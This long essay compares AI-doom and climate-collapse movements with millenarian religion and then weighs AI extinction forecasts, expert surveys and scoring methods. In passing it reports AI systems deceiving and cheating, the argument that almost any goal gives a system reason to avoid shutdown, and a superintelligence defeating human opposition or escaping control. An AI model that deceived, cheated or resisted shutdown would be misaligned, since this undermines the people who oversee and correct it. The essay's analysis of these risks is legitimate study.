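Secular Solstice, a winter holiday, is the most religious-looking event in the rationalist calendar. On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people celebrated it in a Berkeley music hall, with a live band, a choir of twenty-eight, and lights that slowly went down and came up again. At the darkest point the holiday's founder, Raymond Arnold, sat on the edge of the stage and said, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that Arnold has earnestly called himself a "village priest".

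Arnold's "we" included everyone outside the hall too. He could offer the audience company and some courage, but no escape. The last song imagined humans one day leaving the Earth and waving goodbye to a dying sun, a hope for the species rather than for the audience. Anna Tchetchetkine, a director of the choir, said she was "not as doomy as Ray", though she found his fear plausible. Arnold wrote afterwards that it would not be healthy to make AI pessimism the theme every year.

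There are two partial exceptions. One speaker that evening described having a dead friend's body frozen. Supporters of this practice hope that future medicine will revive them, a fate that most people will not share. But freezing doesn't protect them against extinction, because someone has to be around to revive them.

The other exception is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the rationalist forum LessWrong about a future AI that tortures everyone who heard about it and did not help to create it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* compares this to hell. The thought experiment does give those who know about the AI a special fate, but a much worse one than if they had never heard of it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said it had caused psychological damage. So it frightened some readers, but it is far from being a doctrine of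 the community.

Some people who fear AI believe that the world's survival depends on their own small circle, even if they expect to die with everyone else. This is the part of election that fits them best. Lifeboat crews also believe that lives depend on them, and they are usually right. The belief becomes more like the Anabaptists' when people think that only they can do the job, and keep thinking so without any evidence that they are good at it. Leverage and the Zizians went that far. Campaigners who want governments to sign a treaty do not, because they are asking other people to do most of the work.

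### Prophets

People believe a prophet because of who is speaking. They may believe an expert for the same reason, but the expert's claim rests on evidence that others can examine. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether there would still be any reason to believe the claim if the speaker turned out to be a fraud. There would have been none for the date that the Münster prophets announced for the end of the world.

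In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that the best-known voices on AI unconsciously re-enact the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. They closely read posts, books, interviews and press reports, some of which they found by searching for AI together with terms such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They count Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the prophets.

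Their best parallel is between Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" and Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. Other parallels are weaker. They read Altman's remark about the language models "we'll see in the coming years" as the biblical language of "seeing", although he was discussing competition for Google's search engine. They concede that this may sound commonplace but say it matters who is speaking. Harari denies being a prophet, and they reply that the prophet Amos did too. If claiming the title and refusing it both count in favour of the theory, nothing Harari says could count against it.

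Searches of that kind were bound to turn up apocalyptic statements, and Lagerkvist and colleagues say they did not aim for a comprehensive survey. They also point out that biblical prophets spoke for a god, whereas the AI figures draw on knowledge from long study and practice. This is a large concession, because prophets and experts differ mainly in the source of their authority.

Yudkowsky is the most likely candidate for a prophet in the AI doom movement. The MIT Press Reader calls him "a kind of prophetic hero", and Duncan titles one section "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Brennan, who otherwise criticises the community harshly, says that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from its organisations, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything. He was one of several speakers at the Solstice, where he said that "Going insane because the world is ending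 is a skill issue."

Some of his readers no doubt believe in AI doom because he does, and Brennan notices a similar habit of deference among effective altruists. But his argument does not depend on his authority, and people who know it well reject particular steps. Dario Amodei, for example, denies that a trained AI will pursue one goal single-mindedly.

Seagrave calls Greta Thunberg "apostolic" because she restates one truth with open grief and anger instead of trying to persuade people by argument. Her "How dare you!" speech to the United Nations in September 2019 was powerful partly because she was sixteen and talking about her own future. Her authority as a speaker is therefore personal, but for her claims about the climate she relies on scientists, whose findings don't depend on her.

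Nobody in Extinction Rebellion had the final say. In October 2019 a few activists climbed on top of an underground train in east London during the morning rush hour, and angry commuters dragged them off. An internal poll had found that 72 per cent of activists opposed any action on the underground, but no one had the power to stop the protest.

### Evil or mistaken

How a group sees its opponents also matters. If it sees them as agents of evil rather than as mistaken people who might change their minds, it can only defeat them. In his pamphlets at Münster, Bernt Rothmann promised the saints vengeance.

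Extinction Rebellion's language can be fierce. Roger Hallam, a leading figure, called the climate catastrophe "primarily moral or criminal", and the movement's handbook invited readers to rebel if they felt the state had broken the social contract. But the movement also asked that state to tell the truth and act, which would have been pointless if ministers were beyond persuasion. The movement's social justice wing blamed capitalism and colonialism. Such blame may be unfair or simplistic, but it is an ordinary moral judgement and does not require a belief in cosmic evil.

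British columnists called the movement a "death cult", and an official counter-terrorism guide briefly listed it alongside neo-Nazis and jihadists. Peter Thiel's talk of the Antichrist is still the clearest example in these disputes of someone treating opponents as evil.

Lagerkvist and colleagues describe two camps in AI: "accelerationists", who want to speed up its development, and "doomers", who worry about humanity's survival. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) suggests the two may be in a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival beliefs about the end of the world. It reports the philosopher Émile Torres's view that both camps belong to the same futuristic faith.

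People who warn of AI doom mix with people who develop AI. The guest list for the 2025 Solstice included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Anabaptists did not mix with the bishop's soldiers in this way. Individual campaigners may hate AI executives, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the executives being wicked. If he is right, they will die too, so they have the same reason to stop as everyone else.

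### Which groups have an elect

The IPCC's scientists do not resemble a millenarian elect led by a prophet. They claim expert knowledge, but they publish their reasons and cite the research. Their profession is what sets them apart from outsiders, their conclusions do not depend on any one person's authority, and none of them expects to escape the effects of climate change.

The evidence of an elect in the climate collapse movement is weak and mixed. Extinction Rebellion's activists have a strong sense of knowing what others deny, and some think grief gives them a clearer view, but almost anyone can join them and they expect no special fate for themselves. Bendell and the French collapsologists do think that people who prepare may cope better, but they urge everyone to prepare. Earth First! is the exception, because Martha Lee did find an elect there.

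AI risk researchers form a close professional circle, which is a good reason to want outside checks on their work. They do not expect their expertise to save them if they fail.

The AI doom movement comes closer to having an elect, because the community behind it once promised readers a better way of thinking and a part in deciding humanity's future. Some people took that promise very seriously, and a few small groups came to resemble the millenarian sects Norman Cohn described, but most of the movement did not. The wider movement has an unusually influential founder and a good deal of confidence in its own judgement, but its members don't expect being right to help them survive.

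## Superhuman power and the human power to prevent the end

The Anabaptists at Münster expected God to rescue them. Norman Cohn's fifth test, the miraculous, concerns this kind of help. Scholars who apply this test to modern movements usually accept a superhuman agent in place of a supernatural one. The nearest candidate is an Earth with a will of its own in the climate case and a superintelligence in the AI case.

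Cohn asked who would bring about salvation, but critics often misread his test and look for whoever causes the disaster. Believers at Münster expected God to do both. Another movement might believe that an immensely powerful being will kill everyone unless diplomats prevent it. That movement believes in a superhuman agent but does not expect it to save anyone.

### Carbon dioxide and Gaia

The main cause of global warming is carbon dioxide, a gas that lets sunlight through and absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off, as the physicist John Tyndall found by experiment in 1859. The gas has no purposes for anyone to interpret, and a tonne of it has the same effect whether the person who emits it is good or bad.

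Clare Heyward and Steve Rayner, who studied the politics of engineering the climate, used a looser version of Cohn's test. According to Skrimshire, they counted as one mark of millenarianism the belief that an external force brings about the end, and thought such beliefs helped explain why talk of climate "tipping points" succeeded. But it is odd to call warming external when people cause it with cars and power stations.

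Some writers give the Earth a will. Wojcik (2011), in *Avertive Apocalypticism*, describes Wiccans who regard the planet as a living being or a goddess and see natural disasters as its way of cleansing itself or punishing people. He also quotes the New Age author Moira Timms: "It is the Earth who calls. We ignore Her at our own peril". The French philosopher Bruno Latour was more guarded. According to Skrimshire, Latour used the name Gaia for an Earth that responds to what people do, because he thought treating nature as a neutral object of science had failed to convince people they had a stake in its future.

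"Responds" can be just a figure of speech. Thawing permafrost releases methane, and calling this Gaia's answer doesn't change the forecast. If a goddess is punishing us, however, the forecast depends on her mood, and a ritual might placate her. Some of the people Wojcik describes believe that their healing rituals have already held off catastrophe. Extinction Rebellion's activists, by contrast, held grief workshops to change the participants rather than the weather.

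### Ockham's God and the superintelligence

AI is a harder case, because a superintelligence would have goals and far more ability than any human. Moynihan finds a precedent in medieval arguments about God's omnipotence. Some philosophers held that everything in the universe had a rational reason for being as it was. Ashʿarite Muslim theologians, and later Christians such as the Franciscan William of Ockham, objected that this limited God's freedom to make things differently.

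These theologians distinguished God's "ordered" power, which is how God has chosen to act, from God's "absolute" power, which is everything God could do. In the thought experiments that followed, God could manipulate matter and minds without limit, and people could not use human ideas of goodness to predict what God would do. Moynihan reports that some historians think this prospect haunted Descartes and drove him to look for something he could not doubt.

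Moynihan compares the two kinds of power to aligned and unaligned AI. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Like the God of the thought experiments, the AI has enormous power that has nothing to do with virtue or vice.

This likeness is real, and more specific than the usual remark that both stories finish with the end of the world. But the theologians assumed that God was omnipotent and asked what followed, whereas people who worry about AI have to show that a machine could become powerful enough to be dangerous. Their argument rests on claims about optimisation and capability that anyone can examine without theology.

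The claims about optimisation are that training can produce unintended goals, and that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers can look for unintended goals in existing systems and test how those systems behave when someone is about to switch them off. The deception and cheating that Dario Amodei lists are some evidence of unintended goals. His objection, that trained systems do not pursue one goal single-mindedly, is also a claim about how AI works.

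The claim about capability is that a superintelligence could defeat human opposition. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, played a hundred games against one of the strongest existing programs and lost none. A grandmaster could have predicted that it would beat him without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar in science, persuasion and strategy. This is a big extension from chess, where the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. An AI acting in the world would need electricity, equipment and time for experiments, and it is unclear how far cleverness can make up for a lack of them.

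The argument can become theological when someone answers every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would think of a way round it, which assumes that the machine is omnipotent. A more careful argument requires only that AI become far more capable than people, just as people were capable enough to drive the dodo to extinction without being omnipotent. It is uncertain whether AI could get that far ahead of us, but that is an empirical question about computers and people. Moynihan, who accepts that the risks are real, offers the religious parallel as a reason to watch for distortions in how people think about them.

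The AI optimists fit Cohn's test better than the pessimists do, because someone who expects an aligned superintelligence to abolish poverty and death expects a superhuman agent to bring salvation.

### Preventing the end

Wojcik contrasts people who think the end is fixed with people who think they can stop it. The fatalists include dispensationalists, evangelical Christians who believe the last days will follow a timetable set by God. They often regard attempts to prevent the destruction as heresy and a waste of time.

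Avertive apocalypticism is the belief that the end is near but can be prevented if people act in the right way. For more than twenty years Veronica Lueken, a Catholic visionary in New York, relayed warnings that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would soon kill three-quarters of humanity. She said that prayer, penance and a return to traditional Catholicism could avert them. Wessinger, following Wojcik, uses the term "avertive millennialism" for the belief, held by some, that an elect will also be saved once believers have averted the disaster.

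"Avertive" describes most campaigners in both movements better than "fatalist" does. Extinction Rebellion and PauseAI make demands of governments because they think governments can still prevent the worst. Mascareño's "inevitable yet avoidable" script is much the same idea. Even very gloomy campaigners usually fit. When Raymond Arnold told the Solstice audience that he didn't think we would make it, he was predicting failure, which is different from thinking success is impossible.

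The clearest exceptions are among the French collapsologists. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, quotes a 2019 book in which Yves Cochet calls the collapse of globalised society "certain" by 2030, give or take a few years. Cochet says that people, however powerful, can now change the course of events only marginally.

But the avertive category may be so wide that it covers any campaign against a grave danger. Wojcik extends it to secular warnings, including Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which argued that a large nuclear war would end civilisation and that disarmament could prevent one. Nuclear war is a good test of the category because few people doubt that the weapons exist or that using thousands of them would be catastrophic. If Schell's book is avertive apocalypticism, so are the speeches of many physicists and diplomats who worked to limit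 the weapons.

The Church Universal and Triumphant, a new religious movement in Montana, feared the same war. Its leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, named 15 March 1990 as one possible date for a disaster that might include a Soviet missile attack. Members carried hundreds of tons of food into fallout shelters. They also chanted prayers called "decrees" to counteract 25,000 years of negative karma.

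Both Schell and Prophet's followers thought that a nuclear catastrophe might be close and that people could prevent it, but they differed over how. Schell's method was disarmament, which removes the missiles that could be fired and which inspectors can check by counting warheads. Prophet's followers relied on changing karma, which nobody can measure. Belonging to a category that includes both Schell and Prophet is therefore very poor evidence that a campaign is religious.

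Wojcik says that in most of the cases he studied, people can avert the end only by obeying a divine or superhuman authority. This narrower version would exclude Schell, Extinction Rebellion and PauseAI. The wider version is still useful against critics who imagine that campaigners are resigned to the end or looking forward to it.

### Jonah's forty days

A prophesied disaster can sometimes be averted, as in the biblical story of Jonah. God sends him to the Assyrian city of Nineveh, where he announces, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" He mentions no conditions, but the king and the people repent, and God spares the city. Campaigners might reply that prophets announce what is fated, while campaigners only say what will happen unless people act, but Jonah's prophecy also turned out to depend on what people did.

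In the Book of Jeremiah, God says he will relent if a nation he has threatened to destroy turns from its evil. *The "Weeping Prophet" and "Pouting Prophet" in Dialogue* (Yates, 2016) points out that the books of Jeremiah and Jonah both present repentance as the proper response to a prophecy.

Jonah had a practical reason to be upset. According to the Book of Deuteronomy, a prediction that fails did not come from God, so by saving Nineveh he risked looking like a fraud. Tiemeyer (2017), in *Peace for Our Time*, describes a rabbinic tradition in which God had already sent Jonah to prophesy against Jerusalem, its people repented, and the Israelites called him a false prophet. In that tradition, he fled the mission to Nineveh because he did not want foreigners to call him one too.

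Tiemeyer doubts that explanation because the book's first readers probably knew that Nineveh's enemies had since destroyed it, which in her view vindicated Jonah. But Jonah had said the city would fall in forty days, and it fell in 612 BC, more than a century after the story is set.

Religious prophecy was often conditional, so campaigners cannot avoid the comparison just by making their warnings conditional too. The prophets at Münster were less flexible than Jonah, since they told believers how to escape the destruction but gave nobody a way to prevent it.

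### Jonas, Dupuy and warnings that defeat themselves

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about responsibility in an age of powerful technology, defended people who, like Jonah, warn of a disaster that then doesn't happen. He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out all right, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

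Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, quotes this passage and finds a paradox in such warnings. France's traffic service, Bison Futé, forecasts jams so that motorists will travel at other times. Its forecasts are not paradoxical because they describe what would happen if nobody changed their plans, whereas a prophet claims to describe what will happen. Dupuy thinks prophets of doom need to make this claim because people can know about a danger without believing in it until it seems as fixed as the past. But once they believe the future is fixed, they have no reason to act. He calls this the Jonah paradox, after both the prophet and the philosopher, according to Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*.

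Dupuy illustrates this idea with a parable by Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, goes into the city dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false."

Dupuy's own answer is to announce a future that somehow contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance, while giving the catastrophe as little weight as possible. He has in mind the several dozen times nuclear war nearly began. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, thought the world had simply been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected people by keeping them afraid.

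This is an interesting account of fear, but most campaigners don't need it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "If", so their warning is conditional, which makes it closer to the traffic service's than to Noah's. Dupuy's criticism applies better to the collapsologists. He thinks their cause is just, but that they announce collapse as certain and don't use their influence to help people avoid it.

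Jonas's defence also has a problem, because a warning that worked can look just like a false alarm if the disaster does not happen. Prophet could use this defence as readily as any climate campaigner can. More than a year after the shelters emptied, she told her church that its prayers and preparations had prevented nuclear war. She had said several times beforehand that they might, so she did not simply invent the excuse afterwards.

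### Evidence from the ozone layer

To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, we need evidence that the danger was real and that people's response to the warning reduced it. Scientists have both kinds of evidence about the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of the gases. That year James Anderson, the chemist who later misjudged the Arctic ice, sent instruments into the hole on a high-flying aircraft and found that reactive chlorine rose sharply where ozone fell, which was direct evidence for the 1974 warning.

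The hole has since begun to recover. The United Nations' weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. One good year is weak evidence of recovery, though, because the size of the hole also depends on the weather. Even several good years could, in principle, be due to lucky weather.

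Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*. They used fingerprinting, a method that Klaus Hasselmann pioneered in climate science to separate human influence from natural variation, according to MIT. It works because different causes produce different patterns. If falling emissions are responsible, ozone should recover more at some heights and in some months than in others, and natural variation is unlikely to produce the same combination by chance. The researchers found the pattern expected from falling emissions and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that natural variation alone did not explain it. Solomon told MIT News that the result "shows we can actually solve environmental problems."

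The study does not show exactly how bad the damage would have become without the treaty. Scientists have to model that scenario, but they can base the model on chemistry they have checked. Prophet's church had no comparable basis for linking its prayers to the absence of a war.

Climate scientists could produce similar evidence if emissions fall and warming slows. It would be much harder to show that a campaign had prevented the collapse of society, because there is only one world economy and no agreed theory of how it would break down.

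The problem is worst for AI, because if a treaty stopped everyone from building a superintelligence, nobody could observe whether it would have killed us. The ozone hole appeared while most of the layer was still intact, so people saw some of the damage in time to act. The nearest equivalent for AI would be misbehaviour in weaker systems, especially if it got worse as they became more capable and developers' remedies stopped working. Campaigners and sceptics could both say in advance what they expect tests of these systems to find. The results would be better evidence than survival alone, though they would not settle the matter, because a superintelligence might behave differently from anything researchers had tested.

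### Who relies on a miracle

The IPCC does not meet Cohn's fifth test in any form, because it describes a physical process that people cause and can limit. It is not avertive in Wojcik's sense either, because it does not predict the end of the world.

Most of the climate collapse movement invokes no superhuman agent, though some spiritual writers treat the Earth as a goddess. Extinction Rebellion is avertive in the broad sense that also covers campaigns against nuclear war. Cochet and Bendell are fatalists about collapse.

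AI risk researchers who confidently expect an aligned superintelligence to perfect the world meet the test for millenarianism, once "superhuman" replaces "supernatural". The others are studying whether a machine could become dangerous and how to prevent that, and they do not count on the machine to rescue anyone.

The AI doom movement believes that people could soon build something with superhuman power, but expects it to destroy humanity. The movement therefore fails even the looser form of the test. Its campaigners are avertive in the same broad sense as Schell and want governments to prevent the end by ordinary political means.

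## Probability estimates and prophecy

People who warn of catastrophe often answer the charge of prophecy by saying that they are only estimating a risk. A meteorologist who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow accepts that the day will probably stay dry. She can show anyone her measurements, and she will change the figure if the wind changes. After a year, her employer can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of the days when she gave that figure. Jan Matthys offered the people of Münster nothing comparable to support his prophecy that the rest of the world would perish by Easter.

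Comparing probability estimates with prophecy suggests four tests for telling them apart. A risk estimate allows that the event may not happen. It rests on reasons that outsiders can examine, so nobody has to rely on the forecaster's authority. The forecaster revises it when the evidence changes. It also specifies an event and a date clearly enough for someone to score it later.

A prophecy can be stated as a probability. If Matthys had given the destruction of the world an 80 per cent chance, he would have left room for doubt, but the figure would still have come from a revelation. Prophets can also revise their predictions. The Münster prophets moved their date from 1533 to 1534, but only because 1533 had ended, and they went on trusting the same source. An estimate that passes all four tests can still be badly wrong, but other people have some way of finding out.

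### How the numbers are made

The IPCC uses a fixed list of terms to state how probable something is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. "Unlikely" means at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10. The IPCC separately rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees. For example, a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has only a 50 per cent chance of landing heads.

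The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report rates it very likely that the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, will weaken this century. It gives medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. From this, a campaigner could fairly say that a collapse is possible, but not that scientists expect one.

The IPCC gives no probability for the end of civilisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or something equally permanent, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so climate change could kill many people without meeting this definition.

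Ord offers these figures as rough judgements. He has explained the AI figure as a chance of about one half that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century, multiplied by a chance of about one in five that humanity doesn't survive it. Readers can see which of the two estimates they disagree with, but nobody has data from which to calculate the one in five.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question and that the mean was 16.2 per cent, because some gave much higher figures. Headlines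 reported the median as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, although the question also covered disasters that people would survive.

The answers depend heavily on the wording and on who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later than their date for machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. These are not quite the same event, but it is hard to see why the dates should be so far apart. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put nearly the same extinction question to their audience, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, though people who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

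Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts survey four times since 2016, argues in the organization's *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. But even a perfect survey could only establish what AI researchers believe. They know a lot about building AI, but nobody has seen how a superintelligence behaves.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was designed to improve forecasts through debate. From June to October, 80 "superforecasters", who had good records of predicting near-term events, and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Hadshar. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion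 barely changed either group's views. The median estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

The two groups' estimates still differed eightfold after months of paid argument, which is a reason not to trust either figure very much. But neither group sounded much like prophets, since even the more worried one thought humanity had about a 97 per cent chance of avoiding extinction by AI this century.

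Those answers predate ChatGPT. The same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, put newer questions to a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, which is far short of extinction. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

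The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, so the superforecasters did not find all talk of AI risk far-fetched.

Some people inside the AI companies give much higher figures. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

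Lists of such figures circulate widely. One in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95 per cent. The people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Paul Christiano's 46 per cent, which he published in 2023, was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20 per cent. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. That may accurately describe his view, but it is too vague to score against what happens.

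### What a quiet decade shows

Scoring is the hardest of the four tests for a warning about catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, another gives it no chance, and you think they are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes without the catastrophe, the odds that the first forecaster is right are multiplied by 0.9, because the first gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 1. Your confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50 per cent to about 47. At this rate, it would take twenty-two decades without the catastrophe to bring the odds down to 1 to 10.

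The scoring formulas used in forecasting tournaments lead to the same conclusion. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the Brier score, which is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. After the quiet decade, the forecaster who said 10 per cent scores 0.02, almost the same as the 0 scored by the one who said zero.

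They recommend a logarithmic score for existential risks because it is harsher on people who claim to be certain. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen, or calls it certain and then sees it fail to happen, scores minus infinity, and no number of later successes can make up for that.

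High estimates are easier to test. If Williams's condition holds and humanity is still here in September 2029, the odds favouring his estimate of 70 per cent over an estimate of zero will fall to 0.3 times their earlier value. Anyone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should then give his about a 23 per cent chance of being right.

For more modest estimates, the test has to come from events that happen sooner. Karger and colleagues propose "conditional trees", which break a distant catastrophe into nearer steps. In one invented example, AI has an even chance of doing well on a programming test by 2030. If it does, very rapid economic growth becomes more likely, and the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 works out at about 13 per cent. If it does badly, the chance is about 1 per cent. Before the test, the overall estimate is about 7 per cent, so the result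 would either nearly double it or cut it by four-fifths. (They contrast this with a tree that begins by asking whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.)

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried the method on the real dispute about AI by asking experts to construct such trees. The method makes forecasters commit themselves early, but the programming test shows only whether AI can program. It does not check anyone's judgement about how much the result should change their estimate of a catastrophe in 2070.

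### The record of climate models and AI forecasts

Climate scientists have been making intermediate predictions for more than fifty years. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed and found that ten were consistent with them. A projection can go wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because its makers misjudge future greenhouse gas emissions. When the comparison allowed for errors about emissions, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

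James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming, largely because he expected people to emit more methane and chlorofluorocarbons than they did. His model of how the climate responds to such gases was much more accurate than his forecast of emissions.

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physics of carbon dioxide, and their record is worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much less than occurred. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

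The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Benjamin Todd had put the chance of that by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94 per cent that September.

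The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the actual pace to about 75 per cent of the scenario's. Todd still considered the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

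Eighteen months is a short record, and the errors in it may not be independent. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The acceleration did last, so anyone who hedged the same way would have been wrong for the same reason. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

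Forecasters have at least changed their minds. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts. They gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI advances that later took place, while the experts gave 24.6 per cent. In a 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

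These averages include only things that happened, so they favour anyone who gave high probabilities to everything and are weak evidence that the experts were also right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025, on subjects that included climate and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that the questions that resolve in 2030 may help to show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views about long-term risks.

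Correct forecasts of AI capability would also leave part of Ord's estimate untested. His 1 in 10 is one half multiplied by one fifth. If AI now progressed so fast that the one half became a near certainty, his estimate would double to about 1 in 5, which would be a good reason for more concern. But the one fifth would be as uncertain as before, because it depends on what goals a superintelligence would have and whether anyone could control it, and a mathematics score is not much evidence about either.

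The 2026 panel considered a smaller disaster, which panellists most often expected to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in systems such as power grids. These could kill thousands of people without any AI trying to escape human control, so such a disaster would not close the gap.

Climate forecasts have a similar gap, between warming and its effects on society. The models' success is strong evidence that carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly the amount scientists say. It doesn't confirm that a given amount of warming will bring down governments or food systems, which depends on how people behave, and Hansen's error was also about human behavior.

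### Whether the numbers deserve any trust

Susannah Crockford, the anthropologist who wrote about the golden age of Earth First!, regards scientific prediction as a form of prophecy. The comparison has some merit. Very few people can run a climate model, so most of us believe the results because we trust the people who announce them. Like prophets, those people tell us what is coming and often how we ought to live.

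This describes well how the public receives a forecast, but it leaves out how the forecast was made and what happens when it fails. Hausfather and colleagues might have found that none of the 17 projections was right, and scientists would then have had to change their models. A definition of prophecy that covers both Matthys and tomorrow's weather forecast may be useful to someone who studies authority, but it is not much help to someone deciding whether to act on a forecast.

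Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more damaging objection in Palladium. He thinks forecasters feed wild assumptions into large models and get back numbers of "no value whatsoever for predicting the future". One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Cotra admitted assuming a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was simpler to analyse. Without the graphs, he says, a group of well-read experts "just kind of feel a vibe".

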